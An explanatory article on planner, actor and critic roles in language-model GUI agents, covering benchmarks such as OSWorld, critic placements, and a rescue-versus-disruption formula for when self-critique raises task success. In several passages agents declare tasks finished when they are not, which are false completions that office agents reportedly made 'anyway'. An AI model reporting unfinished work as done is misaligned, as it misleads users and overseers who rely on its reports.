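# Planner, actor and critic in LLM-driven GUI agents, and whether self-critique raises task success

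## GUI agents, and what a planner, an actor and a critic do in them

A GUI agent is a language-model system that carries out tasks through the graphical interface of a computer or phone, clicking, typing and scrolling as a person would. The user states a goal in ordinary language, and the agent acts until it declares the task finished or reaches its limit on actions. Anthropic released a commercial version, Computer Use, in 2024, and OpenAI released Operator in early 2025.

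Many GUI agents divide the work among three roles. A planner turns the request into subgoals, an actor chooses and executes each click or keystroke, and a critic judges the plan, the action or the finished task. Designers add a critic to raise the task success rate. Whether it does depends on the information the critic receives, the model used for it, and how well the agent performs without it.

### The loop

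Every GUI agent repeats a cycle in which it receives an observation of the screen, its language model reasons about what to do next, the agent issues an action such as a click at given coordinates, and the changed screen becomes the next observation. The observation is usually a screenshot, an accessibility tree, or both. An accessibility tree is the structured text description of buttons, fields and labels that an operating system keeps for screen readers. According to the survey *OS Agents* (Hu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), early agents had to convert the screen into text because their models could read only text, and screenshots became a common input once models could accept images.

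Lu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *CUAWright*, write one turn of the cycle as

aₜ = π(T, oₜ, hₜ)

The model's policy π chooses the next action aₜ from the task T, the current observation oₜ, and the history hₜ of earlier observations and actions. The action moves the computer from state sₜ to state sₜ₊₁, and a new observation follows. The policy does not receive the state itself as input. For example, a screenshot of a spreadsheet may not show whether the file on disk contains the last edit, and a critic that works from the same screenshot also lacks that information.

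Four other terms are common in the literature. The backbone is the language model that fills one or more of the roles, and the harness is the prompts, tools and control code around it. A trajectory is the record of the screens, reasoning and actions in one attempt. The step budget is the maximum number of actions an agent may take on a task.

### The three roles on one task

Hu and colleagues illustrate the loop with a phone user who asks an agent to join a Zoom meeting under the name "Jack" with a given meeting number. The agent taps "Join", types the number, types the name and taps "Join" again.

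The planner turns the request into conditions to meet: the meeting with the given number is open, and the display name is Jack. Some planners write the whole plan once and never revise it, which Hu and colleagues call global planning. In iterative planning, the agent revises the plan as the screen changes, for instance when the app asks for a passcode that wasn't in the request.

The actor has to find the "Join" button on this screen and output a tap at the right coordinates. This translation from instruction to executable action is called grounding, and it was long the weak point of GUI agents.

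A critic can check the agent's work at several points. It can check the plan and flag that no step sets the name. It can check a proposed tap and flag that the point lies on "Host" instead of "Join". At the end, it can compare the final screen with the request and detect that the app filled in the phone owner's saved name. The critic returns a verdict, a score or advice, and the harness then blocks the action, has the actor try again, or lets the result stand.

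One model can play all three roles within a single prompt. The survey by Hu and colleagues lists perception, planning, memory and action as the core components of an agent framework. It does not include a critic among them, and it treats looking back over past steps as a use of memory.

In reinforcement learning, where the term is older, a critic is a learned value function that gives a numerical estimate of the future reward from a state or action, and training uses that estimate to improve the actor. The critic in a GUI agent writes a judgement in words while the task is running, usually without changing any model's weights.

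### Why a critic looked promising

The argument for a critic is that errors accumulate over long tasks. If each action is right with probability p and no mistake is repaired, a task of n actions succeeds with probability pⁿ. At 99% per action, a 30-step task succeeds 74% of the time and a 318-step task 4% of the time. A critic that catches and repairs half of the errors and never raises a false alarm would increase these rates to 86% and 20%.

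Neither assumption holds exactly. Agents often back out of a wrong menu unaided, so the bare formula is too pessimistic, and real critics raise false alarms. The 318 is a measured figure, the average number of tool calls that Claude Opus 4.7 made per task on the benchmark of long desktop workflows described in *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026).

Their analysis of failures is more directly relevant to the critic than the arithmetic is. The agents dropped constraints stated at the start, missed messages that arrived midway, guessed when they could have asked the user, and skipped verification, but they rarely failed at clicking. They used under 7% of their budget to detect and repair their own errors. This suggests a role for a component that only checks the work, but a critic that receives the last few screenshots knows no more about a forgotten constraint or an unread email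 than the actor does.

### Three practices that share the name self-critique

Reports of "self-critique" or "self-reflection" cover three arrangements that have little in common beyond the name.

In same-context critique, the model that has just acted reviews its work in the same conversation. It has its full reasoning available, and the check takes little compute because the model doesn't have to reread anything. But its earlier mistakes carry over into the review. If the model misread the last digit of the meeting number and wrote the wrong number in its notes, the review starts from that wrong number.

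In fresh-context critique, the same model reviews the run in a new conversation that contains the user's request, some screenshots and perhaps a list of actions, but not the reasoning that led to them. For example, CUAWright's optional self-verification agent works from the record of the run and from criteria that a planner wrote beforehand. A fresh reading can catch a wrong digit, but the critic has the same weights, so it will probably repeat the mistake if the model tends to misread that symbol.

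In cross-model critique, a different model does the review, so it is self-critique only in a loose sense. Two models with different training should miss fewer of the same errors. However, experiments become harder to interpret, because a rise in success may come mostly from the second model's greater ability rather than from the checking itself. A weak critic can also overrule a strong actor.

### How the benchmarks decide that a task succeeded

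The end-to-end success rate is the share of whole tasks whose final state passes a benchmark's check, regardless of whether the agent reports that it has finished. A report made before the task is complete is a false completion.

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), the best-known desktop benchmark, tests agents on real operating systems with 369 tasks in browsers, office programs and other applications. Eight tasks depend on Google Drive and often break, so researchers may leave them out and score the other 361. A configuration file sets up each task's starting state. When the agent stops, a script retrieves the relevant files or settings and runs one of the benchmark's 134 checking functions. In July 2025 the same group released OSWorld-Verified, which corrected tasks that users had reported as faulty. Before these corrections, people completed about 72% of the tasks.

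Three other benchmarks appear often in research on critics. WindowsAgentArena, by Microsoft researchers, adapts OSWorld's design to Windows and has 154 tasks. AndroidWorld, from Google, has 116 tasks on an emulated phone. It fills in names, dates and other details at random so that an agent cannot replay a memorised sequence of actions, and code then checks the phone's state. VisualWebArena tests browsing on self-hosted shopping, classified-advertising and forum sites, with instructions or pages that depend on images. Its 910 tasks come from 314 templates.

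A final-state check doesn't show how the agent reached that state. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) therefore scores more than 2,800 subgoals across about 300 tasks, using language-model judges calibrated against human annotations. Claude Opus 5 scores 75.7% on this measure, compared with 83.4% on OSWorld.

XLANG Lab released OSWorld 2.0 in June 2026. Its 108 workflows take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours, compared with roughly two minutes for tasks in the original OSWorld. In one workflow, the agent must file an expense claim in an old web portal, find the correct amount among messy receipts, trace the order through email and bank records, and respond to a new message that arrives while it works. A simulated user answers questions if the agent asks.

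Scripts check the final state against an average of 27 checkpoints per task, and language-model judges supply about 12% of the total score. Epoch AI explains that the strict, or binary, score counts only tasks on which every checkpoint passes, while the partial score averages the fraction passed. An agent that misses one of 27 equally weighted checkpoints gets 96% partial credit and a strict score of zero. The strict score corresponds to the end-to-end success rate on the older benchmarks.

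### Scores in late 2026

When OSWorld appeared in 2024, the best model completed 12% of its tasks. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results dated 7 August, lists Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% with no framework and no code execution. The top entry, Intelligence-Indeed Agent, reaches 90.2%, but it can also write and run code, so the difference doesn't show how much dividing the roles contributes. The gap is larger for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which scores 72.1% alone and 81.5% inside the Pointer company's framework, but that framework also adds code execution.

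The leaderboard also helps in judging the experiments on critics, most of which report modest gains. One framework, Agent S3 with GPT-5, ran the benchmark ten times, and its scores had a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If other agents vary as much, two single runs of an identical agent can differ by about four points by chance. The step budget has a much larger effect. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 42.9% with 15 steps, 58.1% with 50 and 62.9% with 100. A critic that triggers extra attempts uses up steps from the same budget.

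High scores also leave a critic fewer failures to fix and more successes to spoil. If an agent completes 86% of 361 tasks, a critic could rescue about 50 and spoil about 310. Short office tasks leave even less room for improvement. Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) reports that the best agents score 98% on 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint, using only screenshots to see the screen. Most of the remaining losses came from misread screens, and the agents usually reported the work as done anyway. On phones, *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reports that specialised agents have saturated AndroidWorld's simpler single-app tasks, and that the newer MobileWorld restores some difficulty with 201 longer ones.

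Models still score differently on OSWorld 2.0, but their scores are hard to compare. As of September, the official leaderboard had not changed since 25 June, according to Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026). Later scores come from the *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard run by Snorkel AI, a research partner of the benchmark, and from the companies' own announcements, which the tracking site Steel.dev collects.

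| Model | Strict | Partial | Reported by | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, higher entry | 44.3% | 77.7% | Snorkel AI | maximum effort |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | Anthropic, via Steel.dev | modified tasks and grading |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 39.3% | 69.6% | Snorkel AI | maximum effort |
| Claude Opus 5, lower entry | 31.4% | 68.3% | Snorkel AI | maximum effort |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.3% | 62.7% | Snorkel AI | maximum effort |
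| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | *OSWorld 2.0* | best result at release |
| GPT-6 Astra | not given | 72.6% | OpenAI | offline subset of tasks |

Snorkel AI's leaderboard has two entries for Claude Opus 5 at every effort setting. Their strict scores differ by 3 to 13 points, with no explanation. Steel.dev warns that the June and August releases of the benchmark differ in tasks and grading, which may explain the gaps. The best strict score is therefore between 31% and 44%, depending on which entry one trusts.

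The harness also affects these numbers. Lu and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 a terminal in place of the usual screen-and-mouse tools, and its strict score rose from 13.9% to 25.7% at a lower cost per task. If a study both changes the harness and adds a critic, its results don't show whether the critic caused the gain.

A critic seems to have the most to offer in closing the gap between the strict and partial columns. An agent that passes three quarters of the checkpoints but finishes fewer than half of the tasks fails many attempts on a few details, and a good check before submission might catch some of those errors. A critic is less likely to help on the longest workflows, because strict completion there falls to nearly zero whatever the step budget.

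## How the three roles are built and connected

In the agents described here, each role is a separate prompt, often to the same model. The harness copies selected outputs of one role into the prompt of the next, so a critic can catch a missed detail only if the harness gives it evidence of that detail. Agents differ in which fields go into each prompt and in how the harness uses the answer.

### What each role receives and returns

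The planner usually receives more information about the run than the actor or critic. *LocalLSTC* (2026), an architecture for agents that run on the user's own hardware, gives its planner seven fields: the task instruction, the current subgoal, a condensed history, the most recent steps, a recovery hint (feedback about what has gone wrong), the name of the foreground application, and the current screenshot. Most planners return an ordered list of subgoals in plain language.

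Some harnesses attach a status to every item on that list. *StructAgent* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) marks each requirement as pending, verified or invalidated, and only the critic's decisions can change the status. If the actor reports that it has exported a file, the harness logs the report and leaves the requirement pending.

The actor receives the subgoal, the current screen and any feedback, and it returns one action with a position on the screen. Some models write pixel coordinates directly, as in click(x, y). Wu and colleagues' actor uses a grid from 0 to 1000, which the harness converts to pixels. *Agent S* (Agashe, Han and colleagues, 2025) numbers every element in the accessibility tree, so the model writes agent.click(157) and the harness turns that into a mouse click at (456, 342). With numbered elements, the model doesn't have to estimate pixels, but the click always lands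 at the element's centre, which is the wrong place for some tasks.

The critic returns a verdict and usually an explanation. The verdict may be a plain success or failure, or it may be more detailed. For example, the step-level critic in StructAgent chooses among "complete", "continue", "no effect", "off track" and "stuck". With the critic in *Q-Reflector* (2026), the agent's execution loop decides whether to continue, retry, recover or stop, so two agents with identical critics can behave quite differently.

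### Four places to attach a critic

Designers can attach a critic after planning, before an action, after an action, or at the moment when the agent claims to have finished.

| Position | The critic receives | The critic lacks | A rejection goes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| After planning | request, plan, starting screen | every later screen | the planner |
| Before an action | subgoal, current screen, proposed action | the action's effect | the planner or actor, with the screen unchanged |
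| After an action | screens before and after, the action, its stated purpose | usually files and saved settings, often earlier steps | the next planner and actor calls |
| At the claim of completion | request, action history, last few screens, sometimes files and settings | most earlier screens | the actor, which has to continue |

A plan critic needs little compute, since it can run once per task. Comparing the plan with the request would have exposed an error in one of Agent S's recorded failures, where the user wanted a spreadsheet column filled with "No. 1", "No. 2" and so on, but the plan was to type "1". A plan critic can't detect that a menu item is missing from this version of the program, however. WorldGUI-Agent, a framework for desktop tasks, includes a plan critic.

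Only a pre-action critic can stop an irreversible step such as sending an email. *Adaptive Multimodal Agents-Based Framework for Automatic Workflow Execution* (2026) describes one that checks whether the proposed action makes sense for the current subgoal and screen. If the critic rejects the action, the subgoal planner revises its strategy and the actor then proposes a new action. Because this critic has to predict the action's effect, it will approve a sensible click even if the application will ignore it.

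After the action, the critic can compare the screenshots from before and after it. In *Q-Reflector*, a small vision-language model receives both screenshots, the task, the action and the recent actions. In a single call, it writes the conditions that should have held before and after the action, then a rationale and a yes-or-no verdict on whether the step was a valid move towards the goal, rather than on whether the task is complete.

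Li, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *MobileUse*, make this comparison easier by drawing boxes around the regions of the phone's screen that changed. They also run the critic only when the actor seems unsure, because most actions are right and a mistaken critic can push the actor into a wrong state or into repeated corrections. Their measure of confidence is

c = (1/k) Σ log p(wᵢ)

where w₁ to wₖ are the one or two tokens that name the type of action, such as "click", and p(wᵢ) is the probability that the model gave each of them. The critic runs when c is at or below a fixed threshold. The formula covers the type of action and leaves out its coordinates. An actor that is certain it should click, but aims at the wrong button, can therefore skip the check.

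A critic that receives one step at a time may also approve every step of a run that makes no progress. Li and colleagues add a second critic for this case. It receives a progress summary and the last three to five actions with their verdicts, and it runs when actions or screenshots repeat or when step-level errors accumulate.

A completion critic has the hardest job because it must judge the whole task from a partial record. MobileUse's critic receives every action and every earlier verdict, but only the last four screenshots. If the agent typed a name ten steps earlier, the critic has only the written record of that step. The manager prompt in *VLAA-GUI* (2026) requires every run to end with an explicit "done" or "fail" call, which at least gives the harness a clear point at which to run the check.

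In StructAgent, the critic receives up to five screenshots, accessibility text and the actor's last eight responses when the actor hands control back to the planner, and again when the planner claims completion. It can also request one of seven kinds of probe, such as searching a file for a phrase, reading a spreadsheet cell or running a read-only shell command. A definite answer from the probe overrides the judgement from the screen.

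Wu and colleagues tested this on 354 finished attempts by the model Qwen3.5-27B, using OSWorld's scripts as the reference. A screenshot-only critic accepted 67% of the successful attempts, and the critic with probes accepted 81%, with almost no loss of precision. Probes can also fail, because a file may be stale or a match may concern the wrong thing. In 100 intermediate cases where the two critics disagreed, reviewers favored the critic with probes 63 times and the screenshot-only critic 31 times.

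### Agent S: a critic that writes the memory

Agent S, from the company Simular Research, has a manager that plans, workers that act, and a self-evaluator that judges finished work. The manager uses the user's request, a screenshot and the numbered accessibility tree to write a "How to do X" query. It sends the query to a web search engine and to narrative memory, a store of summaries of earlier tasks, including failed ones. Another model call merges the results into one guideline. The manager uses this guideline to produce an ordered queue of subtasks, each with a note of useful context.

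A worker then takes the first subtask and searches episodic memory for detailed action plans from subtasks that earlier workers completed. At every step it checks whether its previous action worked (a same-context critique), describes the screen, and gives the next action both in words and as a command. The harness executes the command and returns the new screen.

Each worker also has a trajectory reflector, which receives the whole episode so far. It advises the worker on alternatives, for instance telling it to stop repeating an action, but cannot block anything. In the failed spreadsheet task, the worker tried five times to drag the same fill handle down the column, and two of the attempts exactly repeated an earlier one.

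When the worker judges the subtask complete, it returns DONE and the next subtask begins. If it returns FAIL, the manager writes a new set of subtasks based on the computer's current state.

When a worker returns DONE, the self-evaluator summarises the strategy and stores it in episodic memory. When the whole task ends, either by completion or at the step limit, it writes a summary to narrative memory. It receives no human labels or benchmark scores, so a false DONE can enter memory as a successful strategy, and a later worker may retrieve it. The evaluator's errors therefore affect future tasks but not the current one. No separate critic reviews the final result before the run ends.

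Before testing, Agashe and colleagues built up the agent's memory by running it on practice tasks, some of which a model had generated from the starting screens of the benchmark tasks. Agent S3, a later version of the system, has no separate manager.

### Mobile-Agent-v3: a verdict after every action

In Mobile-Agent-v3 the critic affects the task in progress. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mobile-Agent-v3*, divide the work among a manager, a worker, a reflector and a note-taker, for phones and desktops. The manager may first search the web for background knowledge, then splits the request into subgoals. The worker picks a subgoal that is feasible on the current screen and acts. The reflector then judges the step:

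Fₜ = R(I, Sₜ, Sₜ₊₁, Aₜ)

- R is the reflector, a call to the model with its own prompt.
- I is the user's instruction.
- Sₜ is the screen before the action at step t, and Sₜ₊₁ is the screen after it. Ye and colleagues call S the device state, but it is only a screen capture.
- Aₜ is the worker's action, in three parts: its reasoning, the command itself (for example a click at given coordinates), and a short summary of the intended effect.
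- Fₜ is the feedback, in two parts: a judgement of SUCCESS or FAILURE, and a written diagnosis.

The reflector should return SUCCESS if the change on the screen matches the progress the worker described. It should return FAILURE if an error message appears, if nothing changes when something should, or if an irrelevant screen opens. In one example diagnosis, a click on "Submit" did not open the next page and the message "Invalid credentials" is now visible.

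When the reflector reports a FAILURE, the manager receives it together with the action, the pending and completed subgoals and the notes. The manager may then reorder the subgoals, reword one, insert a corrective one or return to an earlier strategy. The worker receives the same feedback at its next step. In a desktop run that Ye and colleagues recorded, a click failed, the reflector reported it, and the worker repeated the click successfully. After a SUCCESS, the manager moves the finished subgoal to the completed list.

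The note-taker runs only after the reflector returns SUCCESS. It saves details that later screens will need, such as a booking code. If the reflector wrongly returns FAILURE on the screen that shows the code, the harness skips the note, and the agent has to find the code again.

The reflector's inputs also limit which errors it can detect. It has no earlier screens, so it can't recognise a loop. It compares the result with the worker's stated purpose for the action. If the worker plans to enter the wrong date and the action goes as planned, only the instruction I could reveal the mistake. The run counts as a success once the manager has no pending subgoals, with no further check of the whole result.

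Ye and colleagues noticed that their reflector mostly returned positive verdicts, so they rebalanced its training data. They kept a negative verdict only if its feedback led to a next step that was judged positive, and they took positive examples from runs in which the reflector had approved every step. Both rules depend on model verdicts, so they could preserve errors that the reflector makes consistently.

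All four roles can run on one model, GUI-Owl, which Ye and colleagues trained from Qwen2.5-VL. In that setup, the reflector performs fresh-context self-critique. On AndroidWorld, GUI-Owl-7B alone scored 66.4%, and the full framework, using GUI-Owl-32B, scored 73.3%. The seven-point difference therefore reflects both a larger model and three additional roles, so it is weak evidence of the reflector's effect.

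### CODA: two models, one of them trained

*CODA* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) pairs a general model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, as planner with UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a model specialized in screen control, as actor (called the "executor" in the paper). It has no critic while carrying out a task. Tests of related models on scientific software had shown opposite weaknesses. Qwen2.5-VL-72B correctly decided to open the "Time" menu in an astronomy program but clicked the menu beside it. UI-TARS-1.5 could click accurately but went from menu to menu without finding the tool it needed.

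At each step the two models run in sequence:

pₜ = Planner(mₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁, oₜ)

aₜ = Executor(mₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁, oₜ, pₜ)

Here mₜ₋₁ is the history of earlier plans and actions, oₜ₋₁ and oₜ are the last two screenshots, pₜ is a written thought that names the next target, and aₜ is the resulting command. The executor receives the planner's inputs plus the plan.

Sun and colleagues found that the executor carried out good plans accurately and that the planner was the bottleneck, so they left the executor's weights alone. In training, the planner writes a group of candidate plans for the same situation, and the executor turns each into an action aᵢ. The reward compares that action with a labelled good one, a*:

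rᵢ = 1[type(aᵢ) = type(a*)] + d(aᵢ, a*)

The first term is 1 if the action type matches and 0 otherwise. The second ranges from 0 to 1 and rises as details such as the coordinates get closer to those of a*. Each plan's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes plans with a positive advantage more likely. It updates only the planner, even though the reward depends on the executor's click.

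The training pipeline does include a critic, a judge model that reads the screenshots of a finished attempt and decides whether it was correct and free of wasted steps. The actions of approved attempts become the labels a*. On 377 labelled attempts, a single verdict from Qwen2.5-VL-72B had a precision of 41.5%, so most of the attempts it approved had failed. Repeated votes, mixed image resolutions and a second model raised the precision to 69.5%, so the labels are still quite noisy.

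Sun and colleagues first trained one planner for each of four scientific fields, then trained a single planner on 770 successful attempts by those specialists. On the ScienceBoard benchmark, averaged over eight runs, Qwen2.5-VL-32B completed 7.6% of the tasks, the specialists 14.4% and the final planner 21.0%. Better planning can nearly triple a low success rate without a critic at run time, so when a system adds both a planner and a critic, the planner may account for the whole gain.

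### One task through every component

The run below puts a critic at all four positions. The task comes from Agent S's recorded examples, where a user wants LibreOffice Impress, a presentation program, to auto-save every three minutes. The sequence of menus follows that recording, but the plan, the coordinates, the final steps and the messages are illustrative. The auto-save box is already ticked, with an interval of ten minutes.

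```
plan  = Planner(request, screen)
check = PlanCritic(request, screen, plan)
if check.verdict == REVISE:
    plan = Planner(request, screen, check.advice)

feedback = none
for turn in 1..budget:
    action = Actor(request, plan, screen, feedback)

    if action == DONE:
        check = CompletionCritic(request, history,
                                 last_screens, settings_file)
        if check.verdict == ACCEPT: stop
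        feedback = check.advice
        continue

    check = PreActionCritic(plan.current, screen, action)
    if check.verdict == REJECT:
        feedback = check.advice
        continue                      # the screen has not changed

    new_screen = execute(action)      # no model call
    feedback   = PostActionCritic(request, screen, new_screen, action)
    plan       = Planner(request, plan, new_screen, action, feedback)
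    history.add(action, feedback)
    screen     = new_screen
```

The planner's first answer has three subgoals: open the Options dialog, go to Load/Save and then General, and set the interval to 3. The plan critic returns REVISE, with the feedback that no subgoal confirms the dialog. The planner adds a fourth, "press OK". These steps take three model calls. The pre-action critic approves every action in the table.

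| Turn | Actor returns | Post-action or completion critic returns | Planner's update | Calls so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | click (412, 68), Tools menu | SUCCESS: menu open | subgoal 1 still pending | 7 |
| 2 | click (470, 655), Options | SUCCESS: dialog open | subgoal 1 complete | 11 |
| 3 | click (505, 310), Load/Save | FAILURE: entry highlighted, General not visible | insert "expand Load/Save" | 15 |
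| 4 | double-click (505, 310) | SUCCESS: General listed | inserted subgoal complete | 19 |
| 5 | click (530, 335), General | SUCCESS: interval field visible | subgoal 2 complete | 23 |
| 6 | type "3" over the value at (905, 420) | SUCCESS: field shows 3 | subgoal 3 complete | 27 |
| 7 | click (980, 780), OK | SUCCESS: dialog closed | subgoal 4 complete | 31 |
| 8 | DONE | ACCEPT: settings file holds 3 | none | 33 |

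The run takes 33 model calls for seven actions on the screen. Sixteen are critic calls, and one is the planner's revision after the plan critic's advice. Without critics, the same loop would need 16 calls. For n actions, the loop needs 4n + 5 calls with critics and one plan revision, or 2n + 2 calls without critics. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 actions on OSWorld 2.0, which would take 1,277 calls with critics and 638 without.

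Mobile-Agent-v3 would make 28 calls for the same seven actions, not counting the web search. It would make one for the first plan, three per action (worker, reflector and manager), and one for the note-taker after each of the six successful actions.

The critic's FAILURE on turn 3 was probably unnecessary, because the actor receives the new screenshot anyway and may detect that nothing has opened. In the original recording, the worker's next action was also a double-click on the same entry.

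### Where a wrong verdict sends the run

Suppose the plan critic approves the first plan, which has no step for pressing OK. On turn 6 the field shows 3, the planner marks its last subgoal complete, and the actor returns DONE with the dialog still open. A completion critic that receives only screenshots will see 3 in the correct field and may well accept. The saved interval is still ten minutes, so the task fails with a false completion. A critic that reads the settings file would reject the DONE, and the actor could still press OK.

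Wu and colleagues recorded a run in which the actor appeared to have exported an image from a document, but the critic found no such file on disk, and the agent then extracted the image another way. In a second run, the agent had to fill in the host cities of 21 conferences. It claimed to be finished after eight, but the completion check kept the task open until all 21 were filled in.

The damage from a wrong rejection depends on the action. If the post-action critic misreads the 3 on turn 6 as an 8, the planner inserts a correction and the actor types 3 again, which wastes one turn and four calls but doesn't change the result. But if the auto-save box had been empty and the actor had just ticked it, a false FAILURE could lead the actor to click it again and clear it. Similarly, retrying after a message is sent or an order is placed creates a duplicate.

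When the pre-action critic rejects a correct click, the screen stays the same, but the actor has to look for another route and may not find one. A wrong rejection at the end is often harmless on a benchmark, because the script scores the final state whether or not the agent has declared success. But the extra turns give the actor a chance to break something. In one Agent S run, the worker restored a deleted file, failed to recognise that the task was complete, and kept trying to restore the file, though this didn't undo the result.

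Wu and colleagues audited 83 attempts by StructAgent that scored zero on OSWorld-Verified. They traced 33% of these failures mainly to the actor, 30% to the planner, 30% to the critic and 7% to the environment. The most common type of failure was a wrong judgement about the state of the task, in which the system accepted weak evidence, overlooked a condition that the agent had met, or missed that a later action had undone earlier work. The audit covers only failures, so it does not show how many other tasks the critic saved.

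## When a critic helps: tasks rescued against tasks spoiled

To count the tasks that a critic rescues or spoils, researchers have to run each task with and without it and compare the outcomes. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) did this for three agents in *The Intervention Paradox* and used the results to derive the condition under which a critic raises the success rate.

### The accounting

In one run, an agent built on the model Qwen-3-8B answered 100 questions from HotPotQA, a benchmark in which each question requires facts from several documents. The agent got 58 right alone and 54 right with a critic that could interrupt it. The outcome changed on 18 questions, for a net loss of four.

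| | Fails with the critic | Succeeds with the critic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails without the critic | 35 | 7 | 42 |
| Succeeds without the critic | 11 | 47 | 58 |

Three rates summarise the table. The failure rate without the critic is p = 42/100 = 0.42. The recovery rate, r = 7/42 = 0.17, is the share of failures that became successes. The disruption rate, d = 11/58 = 0.19, is the share of successes that became failures. The change in the success rate is then

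Δ = p·r − (1 − p)·d

Here p·r is the rescued share of all tasks (0.07) and (1 − p)·d is the spoiled share (0.11). The critic helps if p·r > (1 − p)·d. Collecting the terms in p gives p(r + d) > d, and therefore

p > d / (r + d)

For this run the right-hand side is 0.53, but the agent failed on only 42% of the questions, too few for a critic with these rates to rescue more tasks than it spoils.

The formula is an identity, so it always fits a completed experiment. It becomes a forecast when someone estimates r and d on a small pilot and applies them to the full workload. Vasudev and colleagues recommend a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks.

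Their own pilot used 50 tasks from ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. Without a critic, Qwen-3-8B failed 89% of them. The critic rescued 12% of the failures and spoiled 56% of the successes, so it should help when the failure rate is above 0.56/(0.12 + 0.56) = 0.82. At a failure rate of 0.89, the expected gain is 0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56, or about 4.5 percentage points. The best variant gained 4.7. The critic helped even though it spoiled more than half of the agent's successes, because there were so few of them.

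The estimate of d, the disruption rate, is uncertain for the same reason. If the pilot ran each task three times, as most of the experiments did, the percentages correspond to 16 successes, and the critic spoiled nine of them. The true rate could then be anywhere from a third to three quarters, and the threshold from 73% to 87%.

By contrast, an agent that already completes 86% of its tasks, like Claude Fable 5 on OSWorld-Verified, fails only 14%, so a critic with r = 0.12 adds at most 1.7 points. The critic raises the success rate only if d is below 0.14 × 0.12/0.86, just under 2%. On OSWorld's 361 tasks, it would rescue six, so it would do net harm if it spoiled more than six of the 310 the agent completes on its own. The table below gives the highest disruption rate at which a critic breaks even, for agents at several of the success rates mentioned earlier.

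| Success without a critic | Break-even d if r = 12% | Break-even d if r = 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 11% (ALFWorld pilot) | 97% | any |
| 44% (best strict score on OSWorld 2.0) | 15% | 64% |
| 63% (Claude Sonnet 4.5 on OSWorld-Verified) | 7% | 29% |
| 86% (Claude Fable 5 on OSWorld-Verified) | 2% | 8% |
| 98% (short office tasks) | 0.2% | 1% |

Some outcomes would change even if the critic did nothing, because an agent's results vary between runs. Vasudev and colleagues found that Qwen-3-8B answered 57% of the HotPotQA questions correctly in one run, and 68% correctly in at least one of two runs. A second run without the critic therefore rescues about 11 questions in 100 and, by symmetry, spoils about 11. The run with the critic rescued seven and spoiled 11. Neither count alone measures the critic's effect, and the net loss of four is noisy too. With 18 changed outcomes, chance alone gives the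 difference between rescues and losses a standard deviation of about four.

### Detection and response

Vasudev and colleagues leave r and d whole. Splitting each into two factors, a step that their paper does not take, separates the critic's accuracy from the agent's reaction:

r = s·a and d = f·b

- s is the share of failing runs that the critic flags.
- a is the share of those flagged runs that the agent then completes.
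- f is the share of successful runs that the critic flags by mistake.
- b is the share of those wrongly flagged runs that the agent then fails.

If unflagged runs end as they would have without the critic, the change in success is p·s·a − (1 − p)·f·b.

A more accurate critic raises s and lowers f, but it doesn't change a, which depends on whether the agent can find a better action after an interruption. Suppose the 86% agent has a critic that flags 80% of failing runs and 10% of successful ones. If the agent repairs 15% of the flagged failures and spoils 30% of the flagged successes, then r is 0.12, d is 0.03, and success falls by 0.9 points. The critic would raise success only if its false-alarm rate were below 6.5%.

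The false-alarm rate f is hard to keep low when a critic runs after every action, because f is measured over the whole run. If the critic wrongly flags 1% of correct actions, independently of one another, it interrupts 26% of successful 30-action runs and 96% of successful 318-action runs. The agent's own errors accumulate in the same way, so the long tasks on which a critic looks most useful also give it the most chances to interfere.

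### A critic with good accuracy and bad results

Vasudev and colleagues built their critic from Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, and trained it on 7,636 steps from agents' runs on HotPotQA and GAIA. GAIA's questions require AI assistants to browse the web, work with files and use tools. They labeled each step with the final outcome of its run, so a sensible first step in a run that later went wrong counted as a failure.

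The critic's AUROC was 0.94 on held-out tasks, though there were only 21 of them. AUROC is the probability that the critic gives a randomly chosen failing example a higher failure score than a randomly chosen successful one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. AUROC doesn't depend on where the harness sets its threshold, so it doesn't show how many successful runs the critic will interrupt.

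The agents were Qwen-3-8B, GLM-4.7 and MiniMax-M2.1, with a budget of 15 actions. When the critic's predicted probability of failure exceeded 0.6, the harness intervened, at most three times per task. In the rollback condition, it undid the last action and the agent tried again. In the warning condition, the action stood and the harness added a message that the critic predicted failure. Vasudev and colleagues ran both conditions with the critic's raw probabilities and with calibrated ones, rescaled to match observed failure rates more closely, for a total of four variants per agent.

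| Benchmark | Agent | No critic | Best variant | Worst variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA, 100 tasks | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | −2.3 | −7.3 |
| | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 0.0 | −3.6 |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | −25.5 | −29.3 |
| GAIA, 30 tasks | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | −4.4 | −10.0 |
| | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | −3.3 | −11.1 |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | −30.0 | −34.5 |
| ALFWorld, 202 tasks | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | +2.8 | +1.1 |
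| | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | +1.1 | −1.3 |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | +0.5 | −0.8 |

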